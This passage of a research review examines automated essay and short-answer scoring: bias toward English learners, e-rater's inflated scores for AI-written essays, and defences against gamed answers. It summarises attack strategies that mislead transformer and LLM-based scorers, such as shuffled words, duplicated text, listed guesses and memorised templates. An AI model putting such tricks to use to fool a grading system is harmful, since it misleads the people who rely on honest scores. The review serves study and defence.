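Yang and colleagues conclude that models trained on the prompt they score are often more biased by economic status. On average, these models had significant results on 2.0 prompts for OSA, 2.4 for OSD and 2.4 for CSD, compared with 0.5, 2.25 and 1.25 for the models that scored new prompts. But most of this difference comes from one same-prompt model, SkipFlow. Without it, the same-prompt averages are 0, 0.5 and 2.5, so these models look less biased than the new-prompt models on OSA and OSD.

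They also conclude that, for scoring new prompts, traditional models with carefully engineered features are more promising than complex neural networks for combining accuracy with fairness. SVM (Reduced) supports this for accuracy, since it had the highest QWK of the four models in that group. But RankSVM, another traditional model with designed features, was less accurate than the neural network PAES and had more significant results. Neither PAES nor TDNN, the other neural network in the group, is a fine-tuned transformer. The study tested its two BERT models only on familiar prompts, where the researchers recommend BERT for both accuracy and fairness.

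The evidence on fairness is even weaker. SVM (Reduced) did best for economic status, with one significant result and an average error difference of 0.001 points, but over all five characteristics it had ten significant results and PAES had six. At a 5% significance level, we would expect about nine significant results in 180 tests by chance, so counts between five and ten do not show that one model is fairer than another.

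The results for English learners slightly favour the transformers. SVM (Full) had four significant results and SVM (Reduced) had five, compared with one for each BERT model. The average error difference was 0.08 points for SVM (Full), 0.06 for SVM (Reduced) and about 0.02 for the BERT models. All the significant results for the two SVMs came from three prompts on which 22% to 28% of the writers were English learners. On the other nine prompts, English learners were at most about 7% of the writers, which makes a difference between groups hard to detect.

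No later study appears to have repeated this comparison with a fine-tuned transformer among the models that score essays on new prompts. Bexte and colleagues tested such a transformer on the same corpus, but they did not include a feature-based model or measure fairness. The 2024 study's conclusion therefore remains untested for the two kinds of model compared here.

### Why a score gap does not prove reliance

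If a model gives English learners lower scores than other students, the simplest explanation may be that human raters do too. Writing tests usually measure control of the language, so a difference in average scores can reflect a difference in the skills being tested. OSD therefore compares each machine score with the human score for the same essay.

Comparing only students with the same human score can create a gap between groups even when there is no bias. Suppose English learners average 3 points and other students 4, and human scores have a reliability of .80 within each group. Random rating error gives some essays a higher score than they deserve. This is true of more than half of the learners with a 4, because 4 is above their group's average. Without rating error, their average score would be 3 + .80 × (4 − 3) = 3.8, compared with 4.0 for the other students with a 4.

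A perfect machine, which gave every essay its error-free score, would therefore score these learners 0.2 points lower than other students with the same human score. In general, if the human scores have reliability $r$ in both groups and the groups' averages are $m_1$ and $m_2$, the gap is

$$(1-r)(m_1-m_2)$$

This machine would have no overall score difference, because rating errors average out within each group, but it would have a conditional one. BERT's results for English learners on the first prompt in the 2024 study show the same pattern. Group membership had no significant effect on BERT's errors overall, but it explained 6.4% of their variance after the researchers controlled for the human score. Rating error may account for some or all of this, though a real bias is also possible.

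The conditional measure can also make a bad model look fair. If a program gives every essay a 3, the difference between its score and the human score depends only on the human score. Group membership then explains nothing more, and CSD is zero. A weak model that scores most essays near the average comes close to this. It also tends to score the lower-scoring group too high and the higher-scoring group too low, which OSD would detect. SVM (Full) may be an example. On the same prompt, group membership explained 5% of the variance in its errors overall, but only 1.4% after controlling for the human score.

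All four measures treat the human score as correct, so they cannot detect a penalty that the model copies from raters, such as one for a dialect that the rubric tells them to accept. Equal errors for two groups do not prove that a model ignores spurious cues. For example, a model that rewards repetition will make similar errors in both groups if they repeat themselves equally often. A difference between groups is a reason to look for a spurious cue, but it does not prove that the model relies on one.

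### AI-written essays and e-rater

In human writing, good language and good reasoning often go together, so a scoring model can use one as a sign of the other. AI-written essays weaken this connection. Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, tested how this affects e-rater. They asked ten language models for 100 essays of about 500 words on each of two GRE prompts, 2,000 in all. Experienced GRE raters scored the essays from 0 to 6 without knowing that an AI had written them, and e-rater scored them too.

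| Language model | Human mean | E-rater mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 4.78 | 5.08 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 | 4.53 | 5.01 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.42 | 5.00 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.17 | 4.96 | 0.79 |
| Bard | 4.02 | 4.71 | 0.69 |
| Vicuna | 3.88 | 4.55 | 0.67 |
| Mistral | 3.85 | 4.53 | 0.68 |
| Koala | 3.79 | 4.45 | 0.66 |
| Llama | 1.82 | 4.04 | 2.22 |

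E-rater's average score was higher than the human raters' for every language model. It gave 31.5% of GPT-4o's essays the top score of 6, while the human raters gave that score to 6.5%. Yet e-rater ranked the ten models in the same order as the humans did, except that it reversed the top two. A high correlation between the two sets of averages would therefore not show that e-rater's scores were too high.

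Human and e-rater scores differed most for Llama, an early model that other developers later trained further to make Vicuna and Koala. Human raters gave its essays an average just below 2, the score for seriously flawed writing, while e-rater gave them a 4, the score for an adequate response.

The study also compared e-rater's features for these essays with those for 200 essays that GRE test-takers wrote in 2021. All ten language models, including Llama, made fewer errors in mechanics and usage than the test-takers. An ETS research director who worked on the study says in *AI-assisted Writing* (Hao, 2026) that AI essays consistently did better on language-related features. In the detailed results, however, eight of the ten models did worse than the test-takers on style, a feature that includes repeated words, and the differences in grammar were small.

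Length probably doesn't explain the high scores. GPT-4o's essays typically had about 520 words and the test-takers' about 600, judging by e-rater's two structural features, which together give the word count.

Hao attributes the high scores to the way e-rater learned its weights. Suppose a rubric gives 0.3 points for each unit of language quality and 0.7 for each unit of reasoning, but a model can measure only language. If reasoning rises by 0.8 units with each unit of language among human writers, the best weight for language is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. An AI essay that is two units above average in language but only average in reasoning deserves 0.6 points more than the average essay. The model gives it 1.72 points more, so its score is 1.12 points too high.

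Language quality is a legitimate cue because the rubric rewards it directly. The error comes from the other 0.56 points of its weight, which stand in for reasoning the model has not measured. Hao argues that this does not make e-rater flawed, because its designers assumed people would write the essays. That assumption may still be reasonable for supervised tests, but it is much weaker for homework.

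The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the study does not report human and e-rater scores for the 200 test-takers' essays. There is therefore no direct measure of how much e-rater differed from the same raters on ordinary writing. The researchers rely instead on earlier evidence of good agreement.

### What a fine-tuned transformer might do

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested fine-tuned transformers on AI-written essays with blind human scores. A transformer receives the whole text, up to its length limit, so it could learn to recognise weak reasoning that e-rater's features miss. But if its training essays come from students whose language and reasoning usually improve together, fine-tuning does little to teach it to separate the two. To learn the difference, it would need training essays that are fluent but poorly reasoned.

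BERT gave complex, on-topic, computer-generated nonsense higher scores than an older engine did, which is another reason for caution. But AI-written essays are usually coherent, so a transformer's mistakes on nonsense may not predict its mistakes on these essays.

Any new test would need to use current language models. The models in the ETS study date from 2023 and 2024, and human raters generally gave higher scores to essays by the 2024 models. As AI reasoning improves, more AI-written essays may deserve the high scores that e-rater gives them. The difference between human and machine scores could then shrink even if e-rater gets no better at judging arguments.

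## Countermeasures and their costs

Developers can make a scorer harder to mislead by changing its features, adding worthless answers to its training data, or using a separate program to flag suspicious responses. Each method has worked to some extent. The usual drawbacks are lower accuracy on genuine responses and more work for human raters, and students who spell badly can be harmed the most.

### Changing the features

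Ding and colleagues tried several remedies on their two short-answer scorers. The sequence classifier rejected 77% of worthless answers and had a QWK of .67, while the recurrent network rejected 53% and had a QWK of .77.

The researchers first gave the classifier information about grammar in the form of dependency triples. Each triple records two words and the relation between them, such as the adjective "specialist" modifying the noun "species". Shuffled words and lists of nouns contain few normal relations, so the researchers hoped that triples would help the classifier detect them. Adding the 1,000 most frequent triples raised the rejection rate by less than 2%. Adding sequences of parts of speech did not help, and made the classifier accept more of the nonsense built from general English.

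A likely reason is that the classifier still used the old features. A random string that contains "kg" still gets credit for it, regardless of the other features.

Removing features worked much better. Without character sequences and single words, the classifier had only answer length and sequences of two to five words. It then rejected all worthless answers of most types, and accepted fewer than 40% of the worthless answers built from word sequences. Random letters contain no familiar word pairs, and shuffling breaks up most of the original pairs, but nonsense made from fragments of real text keeps them.

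The pandas question shows a possible drawback of this remedy. "Pandas eat bamboo" contains the word pairs "pandas eat" and "eat bamboo". The acceptable answer "Pendas are eating bambboo" contains neither, and the correct answer "bamboo" contains no pairs. A classifier that uses only word pairs therefore has almost no evidence that these answers are right.

The recurrent network improved less. Removing its character input raised rejection by about 15% for answers made from character sequences or random words, but the network still accepted many worthless answers of most types.

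### Training on worthless answers

Adversarial training adds deliberately misleading examples, with the correct label, to the training data. Ding and colleagues added 1,000 worthless answers with a score of 0 to the classifier's training set for each question. Shuffled correct answers worked best, and also helped the classifier reject other types of nonsense.

An invented example shows why shuffled answers are useful. Suppose the training set for the pandas question contains the following numbers of answers.

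| Words in the answer | Correct | Wrong | Shuffled, added as wrong | Correct-to-wrong ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bamboo" | 400 | 50 | 900 | 8.0 | 0.4 |
| "eat bamboo" | 300 | 20 | 30 | 15.0 | 6.0 |

The addition changes the single word from strong evidence of a correct answer to weak evidence of a wrong one. The two words in sequence still indicate a correct answer, so the classifier can score answers more accurately by relying on word order.

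Part of the benefit may come simply from training on many more zeros, which could make a classifier more likely to give zeros to anything unfamiliar. The original training sets had between 1,278 and 1,808 answers, so the 1,000 added answers made up 36% to 44% of the enlarged sets. Adding 1,000 genuine wrong answers instead would have tested this, but the researchers did not report such a control.

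A chart in the paper compares the drawbacks of the remedies but doesn't print the values. Its scales run to 15 percentage points, so no remedy can have raised the classifier's average rejection rate much above 92% or lowered its QWK much below .52. Training on shuffled answers gave the best balance, with the smallest loss of agreement on genuine answers, while removing features reduced that agreement more.

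These results do not apply directly to transformers. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (2025) tested adversarial training on ACTA, a transformer-based scorer for medical short answers. ACTA uses a version of BERT to turn each answer into a vector, then finds the most similar human-scored answer. If the two are similar enough, ACTA gives the new answer the same score, either correct or incorrect.

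The data were 36,735 answers to 71 questions from an exam for medical students. A typical question describes a patient and asks for the diagnosis. The researchers simulated three strategies students might use when they don't know the answer: copying words from the case description, submitting a summary of the case, and listing the correct diagnosis together with plausible wrong ones. The exam's scoring rules count such a list as incorrect.

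In one experiment, they trained ACTA on examples of all three strategies and tested it on new examples. In another, they trained it on two strategies and tested it on the third. The table shows the share of these answers that the system wrongly accepted. The last column is for GPT-4, which was given the question and the answer but was not trained on scored answers.

| Strategy | ACTA, no adversarial training | ACTA, trained on all three | ACTA, trained on the other two | GPT-4 |
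|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words from the case | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 11% |
| Summary of the case | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% | 3% |
| Correct and wrong diagnoses | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% | 1% |

The high initial rate for lists makes sense for a system that compares answers, because "Guillain-Barré syndrome, multiple sclerosis" closely resembles the correct answer "Guillain-Barré syndrome". Once the training set contains lists marked as incorrect, the nearest match may be one of those.

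Training on two strategies greatly reduced errors on the third, except when the third was copying words from the case, where the error rate rose slightly. The researchers also used ridge regression to combine ACTA with four BERT models pretrained on medical or scientific text. This lowered the error rate on copied words from 6.7% to 4.0% when that strategy was absent from training, but it required running five networks instead of one.

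Adversarial training did little measurable harm to the scoring of genuine answers. The F1 score, which combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers accepted, stayed at about .98. But F1 can miss harm to a small group of students. For example, an answer that gives two valid names for one disease may look like a list of guesses, and if few students write such answers, rejecting them all would hardly change F1.

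GPT-4 appeared to handle lists better than ACTA, but the difference is uncertain because the researchers tested GPT-4 on only 100 examples of each strategy. It made one error on 100 lists, while ACTA made roughly seven on 175. GPT-4 judged 93 of 100 genuine answers correctly, and its errors included rejecting correct answers with minor misspellings.

All the misleading answers in this study were artificial, and the researchers warn that real students may behave differently. Methods that reduce reliance on planted correlations, such as limiting how much fine-tuning changes a network, don't require examples of each strategy, but the evidence for them comes mainly from reviews and online comments.

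### Filters and human review

A filter checks each response before or after scoring and leaves the scorer unchanged, so it can work with either a transformer or a feature-based model. Ding and colleagues suggest sending suspicious answers to a teacher, on the assumption that cheating is rare enough to keep the number manageable.

Their first filter measured the share of an answer's words that were missing from a dictionary. They added words from spell-corrected student answers to the dictionary and chose a threshold that balanced catching worthless answers against keeping genuine ones. The filter worked well overall but flagged about 3.6% of genuine answers. It cannot detect shuffling, which leaves an answer's words unchanged.

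The second filter used perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is. For an answer of $n$ words, where $p(w_i)$ is the frequency of word $w_i$ as a share of all words in the training answers, perplexity is

$$PP = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(w_i)\right)^{-1/n}$$

The filter flagged every answer with infinite perplexity. A single word absent from the training answers was enough to trigger it, because a word frequency of zero makes the perplexity infinite. The filter caught more worthless answers than the dictionary filter but also flagged over half of the genuine ones.

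If 1.5% of the words in new answers are absent from the training set, a 50-word answer has a 53% chance ($1 - .985^{50}$) of containing at least one such word. A larger training set or a model that gives unknown words a small probability would reduce the problem.

False alarms matter most on a large test. Cahill and colleagues tried their BABEL detector on 434,656 real essays, and it flagged only 90. A filter with a false-alarm rate of 3.6% would have flagged about 15,600. But a detector for less distinctive kinds of text than BABEL's might flag more real essays.

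The harm from a false alarm also depends on how flagged essays are handled. On a high-stakes test, Cahill and colleagues would send the essay to a second human rater, so a false alarm takes some extra time but need not affect the student's score. For online practice tests without raters, they suggest reporting a score of 0, which makes a false alarm much more harmful. ETS received a patent on the method in December 2023.

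The BABEL detector reuses measurements that e-rater already makes, so it adds little work to a feature-based system. A transformer doesn't produce these measurements, so its developers need another signal. Singla and colleagues built a detector that looks for unusual patterns in how much each word contributes to a neural model's score, and they report high accuracy in finding essays with misleading added words.

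A much simpler check may be enough for duplicated essays. Ravindran and Choi note that basic preprocessing can detect them easily. A program could then delete the second copy before scoring, which should hardly affect the scores of genuine essays. But a check for exact copies would miss an essay that repeats every point in different words, and the scorer would still have the underlying weakness. Ravindran and Choi suggest adjusting for length, modelling the structure of the argument and adversarial training as more general defences, but have not yet tested them.

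### Detecting memorised templates

Memorised templates are prepared essays with gaps for the topic, full of advanced vocabulary and linking phrases. Test-takers can find many of them online and can use one template for a large number of prompts. Perelman's objection in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, that the detector solves a problem no student could cause, therefore does not apply to templates.

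Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments*, describe a detector that Pearson built for its English test. They decided against fine-tuning a transformer or counting n-grams because such models tend to overfit, learning the particular templates in the training data and missing new ones. The argument is plausible, but the paper reports no experiment comparing the designs.

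Their detector compares a response with a list of known templates and with the text of the writing prompt. It slides a window over the response and looks for close matches, measured by Levenshtein distance (the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another). It therefore still finds a match when a student changes a word or two. It also divides templates into smaller parts, so it can recognise a response that combines several of them.

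A random forest uses six features to detect heavy reliance on templates. They are the number and percentage of words in a response that match no template, that don't match the prompt, and that match neither. In a 200-word response where 130 words match a template and 20 others match the prompt, 70 words (35%) match no template, 180 (90%) don't match the prompt, and 50 (25%) match neither and count as the student's own.

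Because none of the features records which template a student used, Pearson can add the text of a newly discovered template to the list without retraining the model. A fine-tuned transformer would normally need new training examples.

Samant and colleagues trained the detector on 213 responses and tested it on 106.

| Human label | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy use of templates | 32 | 23 | 55 |
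| Little or no use | 0 | 51 | 51 |

The detector found 58.2% of the heavily templated responses (recall), and every response it flagged was flagged correctly (100% precision). Pearson chose a strict threshold because it considered false accusations worse than missed templates. Some of the missed responses used templates that were not on the list, and others contained less template text than those the detector flagged with confidence.

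A perfect precision in such a small test does not rule out false alarms. With none in 51 responses, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 6%. Precision also depends on how common templates are. If a share $p$ of responses rely heavily on templates, the detector finds a share $r$ of those, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

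In the test set, $p$ was 52%. If $p$ were 5% on a real test and the false-alarm rate were 2%, precision would be only about 60%. Pearson guards against low precision by hand-labelling a sample of flagged responses before setting the threshold for a new release.

The human labels are also uncertain. In a separate set of 4,000 responses, two raters agreed in 77% of cases on whether a response used a template (kappa = .45). Raters often gave a template the benefit of the doubt the first time and recognised it only after seeing nearly the same words several times. A detector with the full list can identify a known template the first time it appears.

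After the first release, the share of responses that the detector flagged fell steadily. Pearson found new templates in recent responses and saw online advisers telling students that the algorithm had changed, which suggests that students had switched templates rather than stopped using them. Each new release raised the share flagged, which then declined again. The 58.2% recall therefore describes performance at one time, and maintaining it requires continual work.

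More online videos now also tell students that a template alone won't earn a high score, and that they need to address the question and write longer, correct passages of their own. To that extent, the detector may have encouraged the kind of writing the test is meant to measure, even while students adapted to it.

### Combining a language model with a regression

Another option is to build a scorer whose features are closer to the construct. Walsh and Ivan tested such a scorer for a situational judgement test in March 2026. It uses a regression to combine a large language model's judgements about whether a response shows particular behaviours.

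Suppose a question about a group conflict has two features, each with a level from 0 to 2: whether the student suggests a workable solution, and whether the student considers everyone's point of view. An invented regression might be

$$\text{score} = 1 + 1.0 \times \text{solution} + 0.8 \times \text{viewpoints}$$

A response at level 1 on both features scores 2.8. Repeating its text adds no solution or viewpoint, so the score stays at 2.8 unless the language model changes its judgement. But adding a stock phrase about respecting everyone might raise the second feature to level 2 and the score to 3.6. The regression gives no direct weight to length or vocabulary, but the features are only as accurate as the language model's judgements.

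Walsh, Ivan and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs to identify features of personal and professional skills*, examined such judgements on a related test. Two researchers labelled 162 sets of responses for seven features, and five language models did the same, one feature at a time. On six features, the best model agreed with the researchers less than they agreed with each other, by .21 to .35 in kappa. The exception was whether students said they needed more information, which simple phrases often reveal.

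Much of the disagreement was about where to draw the line between levels. One model, o4-mini, judged that 22% of responses ignored someone's legitimate concerns, while the researchers put the figure at 5% to 6%. More detailed definitions raised its kappa by .21 on this feature and usually by .08 to .10 on others. A regression can partly correct for a judge that is consistently too strict, but not for an inconsistent one.

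The 2026 system used newer models from the GPT-5 family. Walsh and Ivan built it with 26,571 human-scored responses from 910 students, then altered 545 of the responses and scored them again. The originals averaged 54 words. The table shows mean scores on the five-point scale, with effect sizes comparable to $d_{av}$.

| Change to the response | Mean score | $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | |
| Duplicated | 2.82 | −0.24 |
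| Sentence added to name the skill being tested | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Scenario restated | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Formulaic sentence added | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| Rewritten in very simple language | 2.89 | −0.19 |
| Rewritten in more complex language | 3.22 | 0.10 |
| Paired with another question on the same skill | 2.38 | −0.62 |
| Paired with a question on a different skill | 1.69 | −1.33 |

Duplication lowered scores slightly, and padding had almost no effect. The formulaic sentence raised scores slightly, but Walsh and Ivan tested only one, so a student who memorised several might gain more.

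Writing style affected the system's scores more than the small effect sizes suggest. A language model rewrote the responses at six reading levels, and scores generally rose with reading difficulty. The 0.33-point difference between the simplest and most complex versions is slightly larger than the penalty for duplication. Style may not be the only cause, because the simplest versions were also the shortest, at 42 words on average, and may have lost some content.

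Walsh and Ivan created off-topic responses by pairing each response with a different question. Scores fell more when the new question tested a different skill, as expected if the system looks for different behaviours for each skill. But only 35% of the responses paired with a different skill received the lowest score, compared with 13% of those paired with another question on the same skill and 4% of the originals. They therefore still recommend a separate system for flagging unusual responses.

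Any loss of accuracy is hard to judge because the paper describes the system's performance as comparable to that of human raters but gives no agreement figure. The paper also notes that scorers built on large language models have often been less accurate than fine-tuned transformers, though they produce scores that people can interpret and need less training data. Running the language model also costs money, which is why only 545 responses were altered.

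Walsh and Ivan contrast their duplication result with that of Ravindran and Choi, whose DeBERTa model gave duplicated essays 0.93 points more on a six-point scale. They suggest that language-model scorers may offer a way to overcome dependence on length. But the two studies differ in at least three ways:

- **Design:** One system combines judgements from a language model, while the other is a fine-tuned transformer.
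- **Construct:** One test measures personal and professional skills, while the other measures writing quality, for which human scores usually rise with length.
- **Response length:** The duplicated responses averaged only 107 words, much shorter than a typical essay even before duplication.

Any of these could explain why duplication raised scores in one study and lowered them in the other. Fine-tuning DeBERTa on the situational judgement responses and giving it the same duplicates would show how much the design matters. Building the combined system for PERSUADE essays would show whether it also resists duplication in longer texts and when scoring writing quality.
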